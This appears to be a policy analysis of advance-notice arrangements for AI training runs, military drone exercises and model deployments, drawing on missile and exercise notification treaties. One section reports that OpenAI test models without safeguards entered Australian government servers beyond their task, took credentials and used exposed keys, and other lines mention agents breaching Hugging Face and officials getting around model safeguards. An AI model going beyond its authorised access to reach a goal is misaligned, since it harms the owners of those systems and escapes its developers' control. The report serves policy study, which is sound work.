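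Without the approval and the ban, the remaining duty would cover only runs that are small by current standards. Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 operations, three times what the draft would allow. No government would send a notice about a run at the frontier, because the run would be illegal.

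Scher and colleagues take their precedents for the training rules from treaties that set limits, not from launch notices. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

Maloney argues for keeping missile launch notices separate from limits on weapons, and the same argument applies to notices of large AI training runs. The line about notice in the MIRI appendix therefore has a better chance of being adopted than the treaty it is supposed to lead to.

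### What companies already owe their regulators

The European Union comes closest to requiring notice of training. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the highest risk class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. A company that has reserved enough chips for such a run will usually know before training starts that the model will meet the condition. But if the company only decides to expand the run partway through, it can lawfully report it then. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce it from August 2026.

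American and Chinese companies that offer such models in Europe must give the Commission the same notice. In principle, the Commission could know more about the two countries' planned runs than either country knows about the other's. But it has no duty to pass on the details, and the Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

The United States had a comparable duty for less than fifteen months. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to notify the federal government before training and to share safety test results, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, ten times the European one. The government relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry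 for national defence (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on runs above the threshold, including those they planned to start within six months. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

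Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 doesn't replace the duty. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for working with developers before they release a model widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered. Since the framework concerns release, a company could complete an entire training run before it applied.

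Companies send all of these notices to regulators, not to rival governments. The notices matter to an agreement between states because a government can't announce a run it doesn't know about. The US Air Force knows when it will launch a Minuteman III, but private companies carry out the largest American training runs, and no federal rule now requires them to report a run before it starts. The US government could not honestly promise China complete notices until it restored something like the 2023 reporting requirement.

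### Anthropic's delayed run

A company can also announce a run publicly without being required to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his statement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developer intends) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

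As an advance notice, this gave outsiders a month's warning, more than the 24 hours that the 1988 agreement requires. But the passage names only the month, and the words "at least" make even that uncertain. It omits the size and location of the run but explains the change of plan, which is never required in a launch notice.

Outsiders also learned only on 30 November that a run planned for that month had not begun. The essay in effect announced the postponement of a run that Anthropic had not previously announced. If the run had started on time, outsiders might have heard nothing for months.

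Anthropic had its own reasons to publish. Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development in an earlier essay in September, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), so the delay also showed the company following its own advice. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work such as pretraining to projects including alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced training pauses earlier in the year, which Fortune (2026) links to a wave of incidents with rogue AI and to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development.

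In each case the company announced that it would train less or later. A company has much less reason to announce that it is about to start the largest run in the world, which is what a rival government would most like to know. If notice stays voluntary, companies will probably tell governments much more about training they cut or delay than about training they expand or speed up.

### A sample notice on the 1988 pattern

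Suppose an American developer plans a run of 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Each chip delivers 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. Together they perform 4×10^19 FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days. A notice that followed the 1988 agreement as closely as possible, sent on 11 January 2027, might read:

> The United States notifies the People's Republic of China that a developer under its jurisdiction plans to begin a training run on 12 January 2027 at a data centre in western Texas. The developer expects the run to use 5×10^26 FLOP and to end around 6 June 2027. This notice remains valid if the run starts on or before 15 January 2027.

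An announcement of a training run can give the date, as a launch notice does. The location is harder to specify, since a developer can spread a run over several sites or rent chips abroad. If an American company trains a model in another country, either government might be responsible for announcing it, and each might leave it to the other. The 1988 agreement avoids this problem because each government launches its own missiles. Nothing in a training run corresponds to the impact area, because whoever holds the finished model can copy it to other data centres. The sample gives the size and the finishing date instead.

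Twenty-four hours' notice of a missile launch gives a missile-warning centre time to pass the message on. Notice of a training run would be less urgent, because nobody in Beijing would have to do anything on the first day, when the developer would have completed less than one per cent of the run. Even if the notice arrived two weeks late, nine-tenths of the run would remain.

How much lead time is useful depends on what the recipient wants to do with the notice. If it only wants to keep track of American training runs, a difference of a week hardly matters. If it wants to ask questions or object before a run starts, it needs weeks. The quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have covered a large run at least once before it began, if the developer had planned it early enough. Thirty days would be a reasonable minimum and would put little burden on the sender,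 because developers have to secure chips and electricity well before that.

The four-day validity window also suits missile launches better than training runs. Weather rarely delays a launch for long, but Anthropic postponed its run by at least 42 days. Under the 1988 rule, a delay of that length would only require a new notice, which is hardly a burden. Still, with a thirty-day window, the sender would not have to report every short delay.

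The end of the run is harder to announce than the start. A missile lands within about half an hour, but a developer can only estimate when a training run will finish. If each chip delivered 3.5×10^14 useful FLOP per second instead of 4×10^14, the run would last about 165 days and finish in late June. A developer may also extend a run that is going well. The developer would need to update the notice when the planned size changed and send a closing report, like the one that Russia and China send each other after a launch. If several developers had runs of this length under way, many notices would be in force at once, and a recipient who noticed unusual activity at a data centre could not easily tell which notice it matched.

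### Weaknesses of a trigger based on size

Existing rules and drafts set widely different thresholds for what counts as a large run. The table shows how long the 100,000 chips in the sample would take to reach each threshold.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reports and approval in the draft by Scher and colleagues | About 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the same draft | About 7 hours |
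| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | About 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | US executive order of 2023 | About 29 days |

If an agreement between the United States and China required notice of any training run that reached the highest of these thresholds, 10^26 operations, the simplest way for a developer to avoid giving notice would be to split the run. The developer could stop every 25 days, save the model and call the next stretch a new run. After six runs it would have the same model, and none of the runs would have reached 10^26 operations.

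Developers could stay under a threshold by splitting training into several runs. The usual solution is to count all the computation that goes into a model, as the EU AI Act does. But once a model has passed the threshold, every small adjustment to it would require a notice. An agreement could avoid that by requiring a new notice only when the total would exceed the last declared figure by a set amount, such as a fifth. The MIRI draft sets its limits for each run and does not specify whether successive runs on one model are added together, though inspectors at the data centre would presumably notice if a developer split a run.

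A rule limited to pretraining would miss much of what makes a model capable, because developers now use a great deal of computation for reinforcement learning. In this stage, which normally follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The MIRI draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose).

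Even with that definition, two honest developers could count differently. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts, which looks the same on the chips as ordinary use. A developer that counted only the operations that change the model would report a far smaller number than one that also counted the attempts. The agreement would have to state which operations count. It would also need a rule for models that are trained by reinforcement learning in instalments for months after their release, because such training has no obvious starting date to announce.

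Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, and the new model acquires many of the same abilities with a fraction of the computation. If the stronger model belongs to the same developer, cumulative counting could include the computation used to train it. If it belongs to a foreign company, the developer may not know how much was used. A rule that counted the computation behind all of a model's training data would also cover thousands of minor models, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI. Inspectors with access to the training data, as in the MIRI draft, could often spot distillation, but a state that relied on short notices could not, and might not be notified of the training run at all.

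Efficiency gains make any fixed computation threshold less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5×10^26 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^26 in about eighteen months, and the agreement would no longer cover it. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required about sevenfold. Developers also keep acquiring more and faster chips, so more runs of no particular interest pass the threshold each year. The recipient would get more routine notices each year and still miss some of the models it cared about.

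Negotiators could make the threshold revisable. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the joint technical body may change it immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it, so either country could keep an outdated threshold in place by withholding approval. The two governments could instead agree in the text to lower the threshold every year, which would keep pace with average efficiency gains but produce still more notices.

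The agreement would also need rules for failed runs. A missile is either launched or not, but engineers often interrupt a training run, return to a saved version of the model, change some settings and continue. The agreement could treat a restart from a saved version as the same run and a restart from nothing as a new one. A cancelled launch needs no message, but if the developer in the sample gave up after 60 days and started again from nothing, Beijing would still expect a model from the first run unless it received a closing report.

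Careful drafting can handle splitting, reinforcement learning and restarts reasonably well. Distillation and efficiency gains are more serious problems, because they make the size of a run a less reliable guide to what the model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so they set limits in FLOP.

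A crude threshold does less harm in an agreement on notice than in a ban. A ban with too low a threshold stops harmless work, whereas an unnecessary notice only requires the sender to write one message and give up a little secrecy. This is a reason to set the threshold for notice fairly low, perhaps at the European figure of 10^25 operations, even though many of the notices will be of little interest.

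### What the notice would be for

Nobody would mistake a training run for a missile attack, so a training notice would mostly disclose an activity rather than explain an event. Scher and colleagues nevertheless think notice could prevent misunderstandings. They write that the second-stage measures in their scenario would reduce the risk of one side mistaking rapid AI developments for signs of imminent aggression. Such a mistake is plausible if, for example, satellites showed a rival filling new data centres unusually quickly and a government began to fear a secret military project. But that government would have weeks to think and could ask questions through other channels. Notice of an exceptionally large run might also confirm its fears.

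Under their full treaty, notice would help to prevent an attack. The draft directs the parties to assume that any unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence, and it permits them to stop such work with cyber operations or military strikes as a last resort. A government that discovered an undeclared run might seriously consider attacking it, so a declaration would protect the developer from being attacked by mistake. However, the treaty itself would create much of that danger by making undeclared runs a ground for attack, and no such rule exists today.

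For now, the main benefit to the recipient would be learning of a model earlier. Outsiders often first hear of a model when its developer releases it. With the sample notice, Beijing would learn in January of a run that ends in June, and the public release would come later still. Amodei puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. Five months' warning is a lot to give away when the lead is that short, and American companies would object. Their objection would be reasonable as long as they remain ahead, because Chinese developers would learn more about the frontier from American notices than American companies would learn from Chinese ones.

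The case for exchanging notices anyway depends on what each government currently believes about the other. A government that can't see its rival's training has to plan against the largest run it thinks the rival might be conducting. If that estimate is too high, accurate notices would relieve some of the pressure to hurry, but if it is too low, they would add to that pressure and might prompt the government to enlarge its own next run. Outsiders can't tell whether Washington or Beijing is overestimating or underestimating the other, and the two could be wrong in opposite directions.

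Warship construction may be a better precedent than missile launches for announcing training runs. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues also cite when discussing declarations of AI chips, the naval powers had to notify each other when they replaced their large ships. They had to report the date the keel was laid and the ship's displacement, much as a training notice would include the start date and the FLOP. Building a battleship took years, so nobody could confuse it with an attack. The notices helped the powers see whether their rivals were keeping within agreed limits. Without those limits, the powers would mainly have learned how fast the others were building.

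## Announcing military AI exercises and tests that may reach foreign networks

Unlike a training run, a military exercise can look like an attack while it is under way. In November 1983, when tension was unusually high, NATO staff practised the procedures for firing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear forces on alert. Some historians think this was one of the closest approaches to nuclear war, while others doubt that Soviet leaders seriously expected an attack. European states had been announcing their largest troop manoeuvres since 1975, and the United States and the Soviet Union added a similar rule for bomber exercises in 1989.

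### Notice of bomber exercises and troop manoeuvres

US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 23 September 1989. It requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, of the start of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each calendar year. The starting date is given in Coordinated Universal Time, so both sides count the 14 days back from the same date.

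Fourteen days' notice is much longer than the 24 hours required for a missile launch, probably because bombers take longer to prepare. Ground crews may spend days arming aircraft and moving them between bases. Satellites can photograph this work, so a notice sent the day before take-off would arrive after the other side had begun to worry.

The agreement requires little else. The notice only has to give the start of the exercise, and a country that holds a second bomber exercise in the same year need not announce it, so an unannounced exercise is not necessarily a breach. Alberque and colleagues write that the two countries first negotiated the rule as part of START and have regularly used it to announce significant exercises.

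The European rules cover troops on the ground, and their thresholds fell over time:

| Rules | Notice due for | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops | 21 days |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks | 42 days |
| Vienna Document, since 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks | 42 days |

The Helsinki notices were voluntary. The Stockholm and Vienna documents made them politically binding and let participating states send inspectors, whom a host could refuse only after it had received its yearly quota of inspections. From the start, a notice had to give the manoeuvre's area, dates and forces, as well as its general purpose, which an observer can't determine by counting tanks from orbit. Missile notices have no field for purpose.

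Governments have found ways around the thresholds. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers from all the other states. Western governments believed that far more took part. The Vienna Document also waives its six weeks' notice for exercises that a government orders without warning its own troops. On 26 February 2014 Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops. The next day Russian soldiers seized the parliament building in Crimea.

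For a similar reason, India and Pakistan signed an agreement in April 1991 on advance notice of exercises and troop movements. The Indian Army's Brasstacks exercise, which put more than 500,000 troops in the field in 1986 and 1987, had caused one crisis, and large manoeuvres during a dispute over Kashmir caused another in 1990.

Able Archer would not have met any of the European thresholds, because it mostly involved staff in headquarters exchanging messages. Soviet intelligence worried about the procedures the staff were practising, and no rule based on counting soldiers or tanks would have required notice of those. Rules for military AI face the same problem.

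### The US–China memorandum of 2014

The United States and China have no comparable rule. Their voluntary memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), is mostly about policy despite its title. It promotes the exchange of security-related information, such as major announcements and changes of strategy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations*. It addresses exercises mainly by providing for each side to observe the other's.

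According to *In Confidence*, by the American think tank CSIS, the reasoning is that two potential adversaries are less likely to misread each other's military intentions if they know more about them. A new defence white paper can reveal a good deal about a country's intentions over the next ten years, but a ship's captain can't use it to find out why there are so many drones in the sky ahead.

The two ministries added an annex on crisis notices in 2015. It is also voluntary, according to the excerpt published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. It relies on a 2008 telephone link between the ministries. Alberque and colleagues report that the rules for this link set a 48-hour notice period for calls, except in an emergency, and that many attempts to use it have failed. In some cases, the Communist Party's insistence on political control over contacts with the United States contributed to the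 failure.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often either side has used the 2014 memorandum, because notices under it are confidential. More is known about the use of its companion memorandum, on encounters between ships and aircraft. China stopped responding to American requests for briefings on it in 2019, but relations have since improved enough for the two navies to review it in Hawaii in late May 2026 (Jiang 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*). The forum that held this review meets regularly and deals with safety at sea, so it would be a natural place to raise notice of drone exercises.

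### Proposals for military AI

Most proposals for reducing the risks of military AI concern behaviour during an encounter or communication after an accident. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states negotiate an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The new agreement could set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other forces. They also considered marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and closing some areas to them.

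Notice of exercises would fit easily into such an agreement, because the maritime agreement it is modeled on already requires warnings of dangerous activities. A mark on a drone's hull has an advantage over a message between capitals because the crew facing the drone can read it on the spot, but the mark is easy to fake and useless at night or beyond visual range.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and joint exercises in which participants look for a model's weaknesses. These measures could help governments understand each other's systems, but none of them requires advance notice of a test.

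More recent work on the United States and China proposes only dialogue. Camp and Bachman want official talks on military AI that build on the November 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that AI should not control nuclear weapons. They also cite an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 55 countries had endorsed. China is not among them, and the declaration doesn't require notice of exercises. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details. Ruhl's proposal for an AI version of the 1971 agreement goes further, since it would include notice of new military systems that use AI. But notice of a new system, such as a naval drone, would not by itself cover later exercises with it.

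### A drone exercise near a disputed reef

Suppose China plans to fly 400 autonomous drones over the South China Sea for three days in June 2027, near a reef that the Philippines also claims. An American destroyer is 30 kilometres outside the exercise area. The drones fly at 180 kilometres an hour, so they could reach the ship within ten minutes of crossing the boundary.

The destroyer's radar would show the drones taking off, and its other instruments would pick up some of their radio signals, but the crew could not see the software that controls them. The table lists four things that might happen and how a notice could help the crew interpret them.

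| What the crew sees | What it might conclude | What the notice could give |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of drones take off within minutes | An attack has begun | Dates, hours and the largest number in the air at once |
| A group turns toward the ship | The drones have chosen the ship as a target | The boundary of the exercise area, and whether the drones carry live weapons |
| Radio signals from the shore stop | A strike is about to start | Whether the drones will fly without contact with their operators |
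| One drone leaves the area | China is testing the ship's defences | What stray drones do, and a number to call |

The crew can check some of these fields during the exercise. If the notice gives a maximum of 400 drones and the radar shows 900, or if the drones take off a day early, something is wrong. The crew can't check whether the drones carry live weapons, or what a stray drone will do until one strays.

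China would also have good reason to be vague about what its drones do when they lose contact with their operators. If it announced that they turn back, an enemy would know that jamming their radios would repel them. The navy could instead promise an outcome, for example that any drone leaving the area will come down in the sea within five kilometres of the boundary. The destroyer's crew, 30 kilometres away, would then know that a drone still approaching ten kilometres past the boundary was either faulty or hostile.

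China probably already announces part of this. Alberque and colleagues write that it regularly warns aircraft and ships about live-fire exercises and other sensitive military movements, including those on the high seas. These warnings give the dates and the area but do not have to mention drones. A message between the two militaries could repeat the dates and coordinates and add the number of drones, their weapons and the telephone number. The Philippines would need the notice at least as much as the United States, and it has had its own hotline with China since 2024.

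The dispute over the reef would complicate advance notice. When the United States tried to apply the agreed rules for encounters at sea in the South China Sea, China refused, saying they don't apply in waters where it claims sovereignty. It might likewise argue that it needn't tell anyone about an exercise in its own waters, while the Philippines might fear that accepting such a notice would concede China's claim. A sentence stating that notices don't affect territorial claims would address the Philippines' concern but not China's argument.

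Of the AI activities that states might announce, a drone exercise is the most like a missile test. The other side can see on radar where the drones are, could mistake the exercise for an attack and has only minutes to decide. By contrast, a model's intrusion into a foreign network may go unnoticed.

### Software inside an ordinary exercise

The parallel with missile launches holds only if the AI controls something visible. Suppose the same fleet holds a conventional exercise with crewed ships, while officers on shore use an AI model to rank targets and recommend when to fire. A foreign observer would see the same ships on the same courses as the year before, even though a rival might care more about this use of AI than about 400 drones.

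A rule requiring notice of every exercise "using AI" would not solve this. Modern forces use machine learning to recognise objects in images, plan routes and schedule repairs, so the rule would either cover nearly every exercise or depend on each government's own idea of what counts. A government could keep an exercise quiet by describing its targeting model as ordinary planning software, and nobody outside could contradict it.

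The Vienna Document suggests a more practical trigger based on counting things that both sides can see. An agreement might require notice when more than 100 uncrewed aircraft or boats will operate at once in a given area. This rule would also cover remotely piloted drones that use no AI, but that hardly matters, because the crew of a nearby ship can't tell them from AI-controlled drones and would find either alarming. The rule would not cover the model that ranks targets, much as the European rules would not have covered Able Archer.

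Counting would also encourage the kind of evasion seen at Zapad. For example, a navy could fly 95 drones in each of four neighbouring areas under four separate commands. Drafters could reduce this by counting all exercises within a set distance and period as one, as the EU AI Act adds together the stages of a model's training.

### How OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites

An AI test can reach another country's networks without any vehicle leaving the country that runs it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government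 website.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, an internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products was given a task unrelated to computer security. It had to work out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. After failing to find the figure, the model found a way to run commands on the server of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it read internal files and left some of its own.

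Documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November give the order of events, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

- On 19 June, between about four and five in the morning, the model enters the Medicare service after failing to reach non-public data at another health agency.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
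- On 10 September, OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff see the message during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirm that the weakness in the server is real.

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the intrusion nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and had done so in an unacceptable way, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

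OpenAI had begun its review after its agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. During the review, OpenAI found more Australian cases. In one, a model used login details embedded in a public crime map to retrieve settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. In another, agents found an exposed key at Victoria's health department and used it to download survey totals. OpenAI notified the bureau on 18 September and a fourth agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on 24 September. On 1 October it told New South Wales officials about a fifth case, involving fire statistics.

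The first notice also seems to have been incomplete. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but according to Stanciuc, the company later said the model had taken login credentials from the Medicare service. The investigators may have found more in the meantime. A government that receives the first report of an incident should expect corrections, which an officer notified of a missile test seldom has to do.

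### Could a duty to warn have covered the test?

OpenAI planned the evaluation, but a spokesperson told ABC News that the models then "took actions we did not intend". A rule copied from the 1971 agreement, which covers only planned launches, would not have required the company to notify Australia.

Government warnings to ships and aircraft are a better model because they protect people whom nobody plans to hit. A similar rule for AI would require notice whenever a test creates a known risk to systems the developer does not control, even if the developer intends no effect on them.

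The conditions of a test are a better trigger for notice than its subject. A rule requiring notice of "cyber tests" would have missed this case, because the model was answering a question about medical spending. A rule could instead require notice when a model without its normal safeguards can both run programs and reach the open internet. A developer knows before the test starts whether these conditions apply.

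A notice under this rule might have listed the internet addresses from which such models would search the web between 15 and 30 June, along with a telephone number answered day and night. Each notice would have to cover a whole series of tests, because nobody could send or read billions of separate notices. Ships can avoid the area of the Pacific named in a missile notice, but the danger zone for these tests would be the entire internet, and a government agency can't take its websites offline for two weeks while a company tests a model.

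The list of addresses would help an agency that had already spotted something odd. If staff at Services Australia had found an unfamiliar test file on their server, they could have checked the visitor's address against the list and called OpenAI within the hour. Without the list, they would have found it hard to tell the visitor from a spy, because someone scouting a server for a later attack also lists its files and checks whether they can write to it.

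The published timeline shows no sign that Services Australia had noticed anything before OpenAI's email arrived. If it had not, advance notice would have changed nothing in June. Faster detection by OpenAI would have helped more, because the company took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it.

The Australian case also shows why a notice needs a recipient whose job is to read it. OpenAI's message sat for a day and a half in an inbox for public tips, and Norway's notice of its 1995 research rocket launch reportedly got lost in the Russian bureaucracy. The United States and Russia have Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to receive such notices. OpenAI has promised a taskforce of Australian experts who don't work for the company, and the taskforce is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases before the end of 2026.

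A more basic objection to advance notice is also that a developer that understands a risk well enough to announce it can usually reduce it, for instance by giving the model a stored copy of the web instead of a live connection. Governments should ask for that first. Notice makes sense for tests that need the real internet, but companies should not come to treat it as permission to put a model online.

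### Could a notice hide an attack?

A government could announce an exercise as cover for an attack. In autumn 1973, Egypt massed its army along the Suez Canal in what it called an exercise. Israeli intelligence, which had seen many Egyptian exercises, thought an attack unlikely until almost the last moment. Russia and Belarus announced joint exercises in Belarus for 10 to 20 February 2022. Four days after the exercises were due to end, Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine.

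The usual reply to the concern that a notice could disguise an attack is that recipients keep watching. The United States did so in 2022 and had warned publicly for weeks that Russia was likely to invade Ukraine, so Russia's announced exercise didn't mislead it. In 1973 Israel was watching too, but it had grown used to Egyptian exercises and misjudged the preparations for war. Notices can add to that familiarity, so watching helps only if officers treat a notice as a prediction to check rather than as a reason to relax.

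A single announced missile can't disguise a disarming attack, but the 400 drones in the notice might be enough to sink the destroyer, so its captain would have to keep the ship's defences ready throughout. The captain can use the boundary in the notice to check whether the drones are behaving as announced. A group that crosses it deserves suspicion even if its number and the date match.

Computer networks lack even that boundary. A spy service needs to get in only once, and it could send its own intruder through the addresses that a company had declared for testing. An agreement should therefore state that a notice does not excuse any intrusion, and that the recipient may still block the declared addresses, investigate every intrusion from them and hold the sender responsible. This would prevent a notice from being used as cover, but only if the recipient can see what is happening on its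 own systems. In the Australian case, an email alerted the agency to the intrusion 83 days after it occurred.

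## Announcing the deployment of new AI models

Unlike the intrusion into the Australian server, a deployment is deliberate and usually has a planned date, which might make it the easiest AI activity to announce. But the same model goes into use with different users on different dates.

### Three dates for one model

The developer's own staff use a new model first. Outsiders seldom know when this begins, and even the developer may find it hard to give a date, because engineers start testing the model before its training ends. Public release comes weeks or months later. Armed forces and intelligence services may adopt the model before or after that release.

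| Deployment | Who knows the date | How firm the date is | What a foreign government could do with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | The developer | Vague, unless the company sets a formal start | Watch its networks for stray test agents and revise its estimate of the rival's progress |
| Public release | The developer, outside testers and business partners | Often moves | Repair software and warn hospitals and utilities |
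| Military or intelligence use | The service, and sometimes the supplier | Planned, but usually gradual | Adapt its forces and defences |

States would be least willing to announce that their militaries are adopting a new model, since the recipient would use the warning to prepare against it. The launch agreements require countries to announce test flights, but not when they start relying on a new missile. Governments also keep much milder AI work secret. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency has assessed whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons, working in a Top Secret environment.

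A public release is hard to date for other reasons, including that it may happen in stages. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said, without giving a date, that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

A developer can also withdraw a model after releasing it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. If Washington had told Beijing to expect the model on 9 June, it would have had to send a correction within the week.

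### What developers must already tell governments

Several governments expect to hear from developers before or at public release. None of these rules requires anyone to inform a foreign government.

| Rule or practice | Who receives the information | When | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | By release, with some leeway | No, but signatories use it to show that they obey the AI Act |
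| California's SB 53 | The public | At or before release | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public | At or before release | Yes, from January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | No |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute | Before release, by agreement with the developer | No |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | The Cyberspace Administration | Before a public service opens | Yes |

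Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code agree to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, covering its risks and the measures against them. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter one first. The AI Office might therefore receive the full report three weeks after the model's public release.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report no later than the day of release. It also has a rare provision on internal use, which requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, normally every three months. Staff may have been using a model for most of that period by the time a summary arrives. New York's amended law follows California's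 closely.

On paper, the American federal arrangement gives the longest warning. The executive order of June 2026 lets a developer ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offers one day still complies. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond, so companies can't easily plan a release around the review.

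The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones are covered (Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). The test could not be used to trigger notices to China, because Beijing would learn from each notice that the NSA considered a particular model dangerous, and would gradually work out the secret threshold.

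The White House completed the unpublished framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models. Telling a foreign government only the release date would disclose less than sharing the model, but a developer unsure of the rules might still refuse.

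The US government has also restricted who may use certain models after their release. Officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models before the order of 12 June (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). By mid-July the government had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Commerce Department rule of 15 November covers remote access to advanced chips and servers rather than to finished models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

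Six American companies made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may well learn about new models early, though their job is to monitor safety rather than to alert other countries.

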